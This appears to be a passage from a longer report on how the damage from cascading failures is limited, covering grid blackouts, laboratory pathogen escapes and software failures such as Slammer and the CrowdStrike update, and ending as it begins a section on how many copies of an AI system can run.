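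Two blackouts in India show how little the initial failure determines the size of a blackout. On 30 July 2012, an overloaded line between Bina and Gwalior tripped with no fault on it, and the northern grid collapsed with a load of about 36,000 MW. The next day, the same line tripped for the same reason while carrying less power, but about 48,000 MW of load was lost. India's Enquiry Committee (2012) traced the difference to where the grid split. On the first day, the lines between the northern and eastern regions opened, and only the north collapsed. On the second, the grid split inside the eastern region, which left most of the east and the northeast connected to the failing north.

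### The branching process

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, in which each failure causes a random number of further failures. The average number is λ (lambda). One initial failure causes λ more on average, those cause λ², and so on, so when λ is below 1 the average total is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The average total is 2 failures if λ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. The cascade model that Sornette and colleagues fitted to nuclear losses multiplies the damage at each stage instead of counting failures.

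The average does not show how much the chance of a very large cascade changes near λ = 1. The table assumes an unlimited grid and a Poisson distribution for the number of further failures, the usual choice when many components each have a small chance of failing.

| λ | Average total failures | Chance of more than 100 | Chance of more than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than 1 in a billion | effectively zero |
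| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | 8.0% | 2.5% |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a cascade of more than 1,000 failures about 1,700 times more likely. When λ is below 1, the power law tapers off, as in the model of earthquake ruptures, and the taper starts at larger sizes as λ approaches 1. When λ is exactly 1, the power law has a tail exponent of 0.5 and no cut-off. When λ is above 1, some cascades die out by chance and the rest grow until the whole grid has failed. If λ is 1.1, about 18 percent of initial failures lead to a runaway cascade.

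A grid has a finite number of lines and generators, so even at λ = 1 blackout sizes can follow a power law only up to some maximum. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) describes how the range of sizes that follow the power law grows with the size of the system. A bigger grid therefore allows bigger cascades, even if each failure triggers no more failures on average than in a smaller grid.

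λ depends on how heavily loaded the grid is. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) builds on a model by the electrical engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues, in which failures add load to the components still working. For a very large grid, the model gives the same results as a branching process, and power-law sizes appear at a critical level of loading. λ can also change during a single event. In 2003 the failures in Ohio came slowly for an hour and then multiplied within minutes, which a constant λ does not describe well.

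### What the record of blackout sizes shows

Two American studies analysed reports that utilities filed with North America's grid reliability body between 1984 and 2006. One of them, *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009), merged duplicate reports and adjusted older blackouts for growth in demand. It found a tail exponent of 1.2 for blackouts above about 1,000 MW, and 1.14 when it measured size by customers affected. A curve with a thinner tail fitted the data much worse.

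*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts and analysed the two main American grids separately. The exponent for lost load was 0.98 in the west and 0.82 in the east, although a power law fitted the eastern data poorly. The two studies share most of their data, so they do not independently confirm each other. But *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) also found a power law plausible and cited similar results from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

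The exponents in both American studies are higher than the 0.5 that the simple branching process predicts at λ = 1, but that model counts failed components, not megawatts, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

Researchers disagree about why the tail is so heavy. Carreras and colleagues favour the idea that grids drift towards the critical point as growing demand uses up spare capacity, until a blackout prompts upgrades. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* objects that it is unclear how a grid would do this. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation, that blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. It found exponents of 1.37 for the populations of American cities and 1.31 for customers affected by blackouts between 2002 and 2018, which are within each other's margins of error. This match weakens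 the case for reading the tail as evidence that grids operate near λ = 1, though it doesn't prove a common cause.

Hines and colleagues found no decline in large blackouts between 1984 and 2006, counting only those above 300 MW and excluding natural disasters. They also found not enough evidence of a rise. The median number of reported events roughly doubled after 1998, but they suspect that utilities had started reporting more of the small ones.

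Carreras and colleagues estimated that blackouts above 1,000 MW account for about 12 times as much expected cost in the west as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. They assumed that larger blackouts last longer, so that cost grows with load to the power 1.5. If cost is proportional to load, the ratio falls below 3. Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and duration, which favours the lower ratio. However, restoration times are poorly recorded, and the group later reported an error in its graph of the relationship.

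### Three blackouts compared

The table compares the 2003 blackout with the second Indian one and with the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025.

| | North America, 14 August 2003 | India, 31 July 2012 | Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it began | Lines failed in Ohio, some after touching trees | An overloaded line tripped between weakly linked regions | Rising voltage disconnected generators |
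| Load affected | 61,800 MW | about 48,000 MW | about 31,500 MW |
| People affected | about 50 million | more than 600 million (press estimates) | nearly 60 million |
| Restoration | up to 2 days in parts of the US | most supply within 8 hours | 12 to 17 hours |
| Where it stopped | Edge of the northeastern grid, after it split off | Western and southern regions | French and Moroccan borders |

The North American figures come from the Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), which also reports that parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. India lost less load than North America, even though the affected area had at least ten times as many people, because consumption per person was much lower. Many people in the area had no electricity supply before the blackout.

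The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the findings of the official investigation. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, and generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power. In Spain, many renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators also had devices for lowering the voltage, but they switched them by hand, and about 42 percent of that capacity was not connected when the collapse began.

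At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. That raised the voltage, and another 1,655 MW disconnected within 20 seconds, which raised it further. The AC lines to France and Morocco opened at 12:33:21. The trade publication Power Peak Digest reports that the DC lines to France tripped last, two seconds later. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and the total loss was nearly ninety times the initial 355 MW.

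Automatic systems cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, which corrects low frequency. It could not correct high voltage, because it also disconnected equipment that absorbs reactive power. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, too much renewable energy was not the cause. This fits ENTSO-E's account, in which the causes were the way generators controlled voltage and the settings that disconnected them.

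### Where the spread has to stop

An electrical cascade has a limited footprint, meaning the number of places, systems or people it affects, because it needs wires to travel along. The limit is normally the synchronous area, the region in which AC lines keep all the generators in step. Carreras and colleagues put the load of the whole western American grid at about 150,000 MW, five times the largest blackout in their western data. The limit can therefore be found from a map of the grid but not from the record of past blackouts.

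The ceiling can also be used to check forecasts. Hines and colleagues extended their power law to estimate a "100-year blackout" of 186,000 MW for North America. A blackout that large could not happen in the western grid alone, so it would have to hit the larger eastern grid or several grids at once.

Direct-current (DC) links let separate synchronous areas trade power. Equipment at each end converts the current and controls how much flows, so a frequency disturbance on one side does not pull the other out of step. In 2003, DC links from Québec kept supplying western New York and New England while the AC grid around them broke up. Southern India, connected to the rest of the country only by DC links, stayed on during the 2012 blackout, although it lost some imports and had to cut off some customers.

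Within a synchronous area, relays can stop a cascade by splitting the grid. The Task Force found that the 2003 blackout stopped spreading partly because the northeast had separated completely, and partly because disturbances weaken with distance and strong, dense networks absorb them. Most of New England survived as an electrical island with enough generation for its own customers. In Kletz's terms, such separation is an active control, and it can fail or act in the wrong place. In 2003, relays helped to spread the blackout before they contained it. Having no AC line between two grids is closer to inherent safety, since nothing has to operate to separate them.

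Connecting grids raises the limit on how large a cascading blackout can become. At the end of 2013, India joined its southern region to the others with AC lines, which made almost the whole country one synchronous area. The regions can now help each other in a shortage, but a cascade that once had to stop at the southern region's border can cross it. Keeping grids separate limits only the spread of failures through power lines. A solar storm or a coordinated attack could still cause a common-mode failure in several unconnected grids.

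### Deaths in blackouts

The number of people who lose power is a poor guide to how many die. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) reports that the blackout contributed to at least 11 deaths and cost about $6 billion. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later compared deaths in New York City with the number expected at that time of year, and estimated about 90 extra. That is a small number for a city of eight million, even though it includes people with heart or lung disease whose deaths nobody would have reported as blackout deaths.

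Even a short blackout can do harm if it interrupts a critical service. In August 2019 a lightning strike in England was followed by the loss of 1,378 MW of generation, more than the 1,000 MW that the grid operator, National Grid ESO, had in reserve. Automatic equipment cut off more than a million customers to stop the frequency from falling further. They had power again within 40 minutes, but Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* (2020) describes trains that blocked lines for hours because they had shut themselves down and could not restart until a technician arrived with a laptop. Losing power is more dangerous for hospitals, water pumps and home medical equipment, many of which have backup power that lasts only a limited time.

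Long blackouts in extreme weather are much deadlier. Texas has its own synchronous area with only a few DC links to its neighbours, so it can import little power in an emergency. During a freeze in February 2021, its grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW, about a third of the load lost in 2003, to prevent a total collapse. Some homes had no electricity for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold, though the loss of power did not cause all of them.

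## Pathogens that multiply after release

A virus that escapes from a laboratory can reproduce in each person it infects and spread to others, so the amount that escaped is a poor guide to how many people will fall ill. The main limits on the toll come from the population the virus reaches.

### The reproduction number and the final size

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people a typical patient infects when nobody is immune. It corresponds to λ in the branching process for power failures. The disease dies out if R0 is below 1, but if R0 is above 1 it can spread until so many people have had it that patients mostly meet others who are already immune.

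*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation of how far an epidemic goes. Suppose a share z of a population of N people eventually catches the disease. Each of those zN people passes it on R0 times on average, counting the times it reaches somebody who has already had it. That makes R0 × z × N transmissions, or R0 × z for each member of the population. If they fall at random, the chance that a particular person receives none is exp(−R0 z). This must equal the share of people who escape infection, 1 − z, so:

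z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

One can solve this final-size equation by guessing a value for z, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with each result until the value stops changing.

| R0 | Share eventually infected | Immune share that prevents an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |

The last column is the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, from *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*. An unchecked epidemic overshoots this threshold. When R0 is 2, new infections start to fall once half the population has had the disease, but many people are infectious by then, and they go on to infect another 30 percent of the population.

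The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In practice, people mostly meet the same few others, so the true share is usually lower.

### One first case or a thousand

The equation does not include the amount released. An outbreak that begins with a thousand cases is about ten doublings ahead of one that begins with a single case, since ten doublings turn one case into 1,024. If cases double every four days, the larger outbreak reaches a given size about 40 days earlier.

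An epidemic that starts with many cases ends at almost the same size as one that starts with a single case. In a city of 10 million where R0 is 2, a single case that sets off an epidemic leads to about 7.97 million infections. Starting with a thousand cases adds about 340 to that total, because most of the extra 999 people would have caught the disease later anyway.

The number of first cases matters much more for whether an epidemic starts. If the number of people each patient infects follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that one case sets off a large epidemic satisfies the same equation as z, so it is 80 percent when R0 is 2. With ten first cases, the chance that every chain of infection dies out is about 1 in 8 million.

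Many diseases spread less evenly than this. Suppose that nine patients in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 20 people on average. R0 is still 2, and an epidemic that takes hold still infects 80 percent of the population, but a single case now starts an epidemic only 8 percent of the time. Several escapes of such a disease could die out, but that would not show that the next one would too.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

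Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim, but the disease does not normally spread between people, so an airborne release behaves much like a release of poison gas. On 2 April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

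Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, traced the source by mapping where patients had been that week. Of the 66 they could map, 60 had worked, lived or attended military classes in a narrow zone that ran 4 kilometres from the facility to the city's southern edge. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and rarely did so during the rest of the month.

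Investigators documented 77 cases, 66 of them fatal. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, and witnesses put the number of deaths at about 105. One day of exposure explains why new cases appeared for six weeks, since anthrax can take weeks to cause illness, though the pattern could easily look like contagion.

The toll therefore depended on how much escaped, how many people were in the plume and what share of them fell ill. At a ceramics factory in the zone, 1 to 2 percent did. The wind carried the plume out of the city after 4 kilometres. A wind from the south would have taken it over far more people, but those outside the plume would still have been safe.

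Releases of this kind can still affect many people. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, leaked *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. The bacteria cause a fever that people usually catch from livestock. Dhawan and colleagues report 10,528 cases and no deaths.

### The return of H1N1 influenza in 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeast China, and it had spread around the world by the following year. H1N1 had stopped circulating in people in 1957. Most people who fell ill were 26 or younger, because older people had immunity from earlier infections. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, or 76 percent, fell ill within nine days.

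The 1977 influenza was mild. Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. At that rate, a country with the population of the United States at the time would have had about 11,000 deaths, more than 150 times the documented toll at Sverdlovsk.

The best evidence about the virus's origin is how little it had changed. Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, but *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) reports that this one lacked decades' worth of mutations. Hidden spread among people would have produced many mutations. A long dormant infection could explain their absence, but *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* points out that nobody has found a dormant phase in influenza, so someone had probably kept the virus in a freezer.

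*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* disputes this and calls the origin unknown. It argues that one of the virus's genes resembled that of a 1947 strain, so the virus was a mixture that could have formed naturally, and that a laboratory responsible for the leak would presumably have admitted it by now. The first argument does not explain the missing decades of evolution. The second is weak because no Russian leader acknowledged the military's role at Sverdlovsk until 1992.

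If the virus came from a freezer, it could have got out through a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial that went wrong or a deliberate release. Rozo and Gronvall cannot rule out a deliberate release but consider it unlikely.

An accident is plausible because laboratories around the world had taken a new interest in H1N1 after an outbreak in early 1976. A swine strain infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and the US government began a mass vaccination campaign. However, the World Health Organization ruled out an accident at the time because Soviet and Chinese laboratories told it that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for years. The virus also appeared in three parts of northeast China almost simultaneously, which makes a leak from one building seem less likely.

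Neither objection is strong. The laboratories had an obvious reason to deny responsibility, and the virus may have been spreading unnoticed. *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'* (Burke, 2024) cites genetic dating that puts the first infections in April or May 1976, a year before the first detection, which would have given the virus plenty of time to reach three places.

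The most direct evidence for a vaccine trial comes from the virologist Peter Palese, who wrote in 2004 that, according to the leading Chinese influenza expert Chi-Ming Chu, researchers in the Far East had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1 in vaccine trials. The account is second-hand, and Chu co-wrote the 1978 report that recorded the laboratories' denials. Some of the 1977 samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine strains often do, but others did not.

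Rozo and Gronvall consider a vaccine trial or faulty vaccine a more likely cause of the 1977 influenza epidemic than a laboratory accident, and conclude that a laboratory accident has probably never caused a global epidemic. Burke also suspects vaccine work in China, but calls the event an accidental release. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as an accident. The question mattered in 2015 because opponents of risky influenza experiments were citing the 1977 epidemic as a warning.

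On either account, a stored virus caused a worldwide epidemic. But a trial on thousands of recruits could have infected many people at the outset, so the 1977 epidemic does not prove that one infected laboratory worker would have been enough to start it.

### SARS and smallpox

The SARS epidemic of 2002–2003 infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. In the nine months after the epidemic ended in July 2003, the virus infected six laboratory workers, one in Singapore, one in Taipei and four in Beijing. Only one of them, a graduate student in Beijing, infected anyone else. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five others. That makes 13 cases linked to laboratories, the same total given in *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS*.

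Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. R0 for SARS was between 2 and 3. If R0 had been 2, every patient had been equally likely to spread the disease, and there had been no control measures, the chance of at least five of the six infecting nobody would have been about 1 in 4,000.

One reason is that SARS spread very unevenly. *Secondary Household Transmission of SARS, Singapore* (Goh, Lee and colleagues, 2004) found that only 6.2 percent of 417 household contacts caught it, whereas outbreaks in hospitals infected more than half of those exposed. Even in hospitals, exposure often did not lead to infection. *Infection Control and SARS Transmission among Healthcare Workers, Taiwan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2004) found few infections among staff who had cared for Taiwan's first five patients, although many of the staff had worked without protection.

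The other reason is that health authorities responded quickly. SARS can take up to ten days to cause symptoms, and people without symptoms rarely pass it on, so tracers have time to find contacts before they become infectious. Singapore's authorities identified 84 contacts of the infected worker and quarantined 25. Beijing's authorities were slower to recognise the outbreak and quarantined at least 747 people. *SARS Transmission and Hospital Containment* (Gopalakrishna, Choo and colleagues, 2004) had already identified early detection and thorough tracing as the critical factor in ending Singapore's main outbreak.

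Smallpox has an R0 of 5 to 10, which would infect more than 99 percent of a population with no immunity. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory at Birmingham University's medical school in England. Mortimer (2018) describes the laboratory's premises as inadequate. Janet Parker, a photographer who worked at the school, caught smallpox and died on 11 September. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* lists her mother, who survived, as the only other case.

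Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, and people without symptoms rarely spread it. Doctors also had a vaccine and a proven method of containment. *Smallpox* describes how workers in the global eradication campaign isolated each patient under a 24-hour guard, then vaccinated the patient's contacts and everyone in villages within 5 kilometres.

Influenza would be harder to stop, because people without symptoms may cause up to half of infections and the incubation period is only a day or two. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated escapes that began with one infected worker at a laboratory in the Netherlands. Without a response, an outbreak followed in about 25 percent of simulations when R0 was 1.1 and in more than 80 percent when it was above 2. With contact tracing, household quarantine and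 the closure of 90 percent of schools within 30 kilometres, containment succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, but only for an R0 of up to 1.5. Most contained outbreaks ended after about three infections.

The failures at low R0 were mostly escapes that nobody noticed. When R0 was above 1.5, up to 5 percent of escapes went undetected if tracers could find 60 percent of infected close contacts, and up to 15 percent if they could find only 40 percent. These results assume a delay of three days between the first warning and the response, which seems optimistic for a laboratory that might not realise, or admit, that it was the source.

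The share of escapes that cause harm depends on which escapes researchers count. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 80 percent led to cases in the community and 41 percent to deaths. But people are more likely to report and write about a leak that causes an outbreak. Merler and colleagues cite a less selective record of 639 possible releases that American laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010. Eleven led to infections, with no deaths and no further spread.

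Neither record puts an upper limit on the size of the next escape. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. Many investigators attributed it to a laboratory escape, although later outbreaks of a nearly identical virus made some of them reconsider. If it was an escape, it infected thousands of times as many people as all the SARS escapes together. Statisticians have fitted similarly heavy-tailed curves to past epidemics.

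### The limits that remain

For a disease that spreads between people, the identity for severity becomes:

deaths = population × share infected × share of infected people who die

The hazard inventory no longer limits the death toll. Only the population sets a fixed ceiling, and the share of people infected and the fatality rate both vary widely. In a city of 10 million with an R0 of 2, an unchecked epidemic would kill about 8,000 people if one infection in a thousand were fatal and about 800,000 if one in ten were. The fatality rate has no direct effect on how many people catch the disease, though a severe illness is easier to notice and frightens people into avoiding one another.

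Prior immunity reduces the number of people a pathogen can infect. When H1N1 influenza returned in 1977, prior immunity protected most people over 26, which left more than half the world's population susceptible. If the virus had returned a generation later, far fewer people would have been protected.

Changes in behaviour reduce the reproduction number. If people cut their contacts by a quarter, an R0 of 2 becomes an effective 1.5, and the share infected falls from 80 to 58 percent. Cutting contacts by half stops the epidemic from growing, but it starts to grow again if people go back to normal before enough of them are immune.

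The speed of the response determines whether an outbreak stays small enough to trace. If cases double every four days, a delay of 12 days leaves eight times as many patients to find, each with contacts to trace. A delay long enough for ten doublings has about the same effect as a release that initially infects a thousand times as many people. Keeping smaller stocks may lower a laboratory's odds of an escape, but if one person is infected and nobody notices, the size of the stock no longer limits how large the outbreak can grow.

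## What limits the damage from a software failure

A program contains no fuel, poison or radioactivity, so its worst case would be zero if calculated the way EPA does for a chemical tank. Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who has studied software accidents for some forty years, agrees as far as the program alone is concerned. She wrote in *Building Safe Software* (1986) that computers "are not inherently unsafe". Software only sends signals, and people get hurt when a physical system responds to a signal by releasing energy or poison.

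Whether a program is safe depends on what it controls. The same guidance software that caused no trouble on the European rocket Ariane 4 was reused on the Ariane 5, which flew a different path. In 1996 the Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight.

In Leveson's view, the closest thing a program has to a hazard inventory is its reachable hazard, which is the hazard it could set off in other systems it has access to. For example, a program that runs a chlorine plant can release no more chlorine than the plant holds.

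### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. At least three of them died as a result. The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy and gave off X-rays. Patients were in danger if the strong beam fired without the target in its way.

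On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented that combination. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer left most of this protection to software. If an operator corrected the settings quickly, the program could fail to register the change and fire the strong beam at the patient. The Therac-20's software had a similar fault, but its interlocks shut the machine down and nobody received an overdose.

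In the Therac-25 accidents, the beam supplied all the energy, and each treatment exposed one person to it. Feitelson's lecture slides count 11 machines in the United States and Canada, so even if all of them had failed at the same moment, they could have injured 11 patients. The injuries accumulated over 19 months because the machines stayed in use. Leveson and Turner (1993) wrote in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that these were still the most serious computer accidents that anyone outside the military had admitted to. A forecaster who treated the worst case on record as the upper limit would have set that limit at six casualties.

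Independent interlocks have since become less common. In her thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. A single programming mistake could then disable both the controls and the protection against their failure.

### Many machines with the same fault

Copies of a program can all fail at the same moment because they make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Separate chemical tanks seldom fail together, and two pumps of the same model wear out at different times, so one can stand in for the other. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements, such as a situation the designers forgot to provide for, and not from coding errors. Every copy of the program then has the flaw, even if its code follows the requirements correctly. If a hundred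 chlorine plants ran the same control software, one flaw could in principle open valves at all of them.

A rough identity for software, like the one for chemical releases, is:

harm = N × f × h

The damage from a software failure is roughly N × f × h, where N is the number of machines with the fault, f is the share of them that fail before anyone stops it, and h is the average harm done through each machine that fails. A fault on a few machines can still do great damage if h is large, as at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The formula is crude because h can rise with f. A hospital can replace one failed computer with another, but it may have to turn patients away if all of them fail.

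### Slammer and the speed of spread

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and in a smaller version, MSDE. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. Each infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all.

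Paxson (2017), in *Malware*, a set of lecture slides, models this kind of worm with the logistic equation:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected computers, N is the number of vulnerable ones (including those already infected), and b is the number of vulnerable computers each infected one contacts per second. The term in brackets is the share still uninfected. It starts close to 1, so the number of infections at first doubles every 0.693/b seconds. As I approaches N, most copies of the worm arrive at computers that already have it, and the growth stops.

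In Slammer's first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds, which makes b about 0.08. If the worm started on one computer and N was 75,000, then by the equation it would have infected half the vulnerable computers after about 2 minutes 20 seconds and 90 percent after about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The real worm fell behind this pace because it clogged the connections it spread through. At the early rate of about 4,000 packets a second per copy, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million packets a second, but the total peaked at about 55 million.

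The number of vulnerable computers also affects how fast a worm spreads. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a packet sent to a random address had about a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching one of the 75,000 vulnerable computers. If each infected computer sent 4,000 packets a second, the number of infected computers would double about every 10 seconds, which is close to the measured doubling time. If twice as many computers had been vulnerable, the worm could have infected twice as many, and the doubling time would have been half as long.

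The Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable computer because infected machines did not recover by themselves. Unlike an epidemic's, its final size therefore did not depend on a reproduction number. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and each computer that received it left one fewer for the worm to infect.

Many networks were blocking the worm's packets within an hour, which is fast by ordinary standards. Blocking them was easy because few other programs used the same channel. But the number of infected computers had to double only about 16 times to reach 75,000, and an hour was long enough for more than 400 doublings. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections.

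Code Red, a worm that infected about 359,000 computers in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would have taken about 11 hours to spread from one computer to half its final total. That left people some time to act, but less than the 24 hours that CAIDA, an American centre for internet measurement, considered a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response to a worm.

The number of vulnerable computers limited Slammer's infections but not the harm it did. The worm had no instructions to damage anything, but *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later article by Moore, Paxson and the same team, reports that data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, as did part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Airlines also cancelled flights. Much of this disruption came from network congestion, which cut off computers that the worm had never infected.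 Code Red probably infected several times as many machines as Slammer, but that does not show that it did more harm.

### The CrowdStrike update

A supplier can spread a fault without a worm, because its customers' computers accept what it sends. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon software, which crashed the Windows computers that installed it. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). According to Microsoft, the effects were disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services (Computer Weekly, 2024, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some organisations took days to repair the damage. A computer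 that kept crashing could not reliably download the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that there was no automatic fix and that some machines had to start in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows. Staff often had to do this by hand, one machine at a time, and computers with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key.

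### Personal records as an inventory

Leveson's argument is about physical harm, but software can also expose secrets, which takes no release of energy. A thief cannot take more personal records than a database holds, just as a chemical tank cannot spill more than it contains. But the records are still there after the theft, so they can be stolen again. Thieves can also combine records from different thefts. One collection that appeared online in 2019 held 773 million items from many separate breaches.

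Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches that each exposed more than 50,000 records between 2007 and April 2015. A truncated power law fitted the sizes well. The tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so extreme breaches were becoming relatively more common. They estimated the maximum breach size at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years.

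The statistical evidence for some maximum looked strong. A likelihood-ratio test favored the fit with a fixed maximum over the fit without one, with a statistic of 24 against the usual threshold of 3.84. However, the estimated maximum was close to the largest breach on record, as such estimates usually are. Wheatley and colleagues doubted the estimate because Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users, and a theft on that scale might not follow the pattern of past breaches.

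They were right to doubt the estimated maximum. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, analysed American breaches up to September 2017, the largest of which exposed 3 billion records. That figure matches the 2013 theft of data from every Yahoo account, the full extent of which Yahoo did not disclose until October 2017. If this is the same breach, it was fifteen times the estimated maximum and had already happened when the estimate was published, but was not yet in the record.

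The 2019 study put the maximum at tens of billions of records, at least fifty times the earlier figure, on the reasoning that the largest possible breach depends on the largest existing store of data. The number can exceed the world's population because one person can have many records. The change matters to anyone who insures against breaches because, with a tail exponent of 0.35, raising the maximum from 200 million to 10 billion records raises the average size of breaches over 10,000 records from about 3.5 million to 43 million.

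The damage from a breach may be limited by the size of a company's largest single database rather than by the total data it holds. In the 2015 study, the size of a company's worst breaches grew with its market value to the power 0.66, for companies worth up to about $10 billion. At that rate, a company eight times as large would have worst breaches about four times as large. Earlier research had found that a company's largest division grows with the company's size in nearly the same way. The match is only suggestive, but it makes sense if divisions keep separate computer systems, as an industrial site keeps separate tanks. Shared suppliers weaken that separation. In one survey that the 2019 study cites, 44 percent of 600 firms had suffered a significant breach through a supplier.

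The cost of a data breach rises more slowly than the number of records exposed. Wheatley and colleagues give a cost of about $150 a record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, and $1 to $5 a record for breaches of more than 50 million. At those rates, a breach of 100 million records costs about 70 to 330 times as much as one of 10,000, although it exposes 10,000 times as many records.

### How the ceilings grow

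An engineer who wants to know the worst case has to count the computers that run the software and find out what they control, and both can change while the program stays the same. Reading the program would not have revealed any of these limits. Slammer's 376 bytes would have been the same if ten million computers had had the flaw.

A chemical company that wants to hold more chlorine needs somewhere to store it, and in the European Union it takes on new duties when its stock crosses a threshold. The maximum damage from a software failure can grow without a comparable decision. Many other products included Microsoft's MSDE database engine, so some owners had a database open to the Slammer worm without knowing it. The largest store of personal records grows each time somebody opens an account. CrowdStrike had about 15 percent of the market for software that protects individual computers, and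 Microsoft about 40 percent, according to Gartner figures in The Record (2024). Those shares came from thousands of separate purchases. A hospital that chose CrowdStrike's Falcon software could work out what would happen if its own computers crashed, but it couldn't control how many other hospitals, airlines and banks would crash at the same time.

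## How many copies of an AI system can run

Almost any office computer can run a program like CrowdStrike's Falcon, so the number of copies depends mostly on how many customers install it. A large AI model needs specialised chips that are in short supply, which may physically limit the number of copies.

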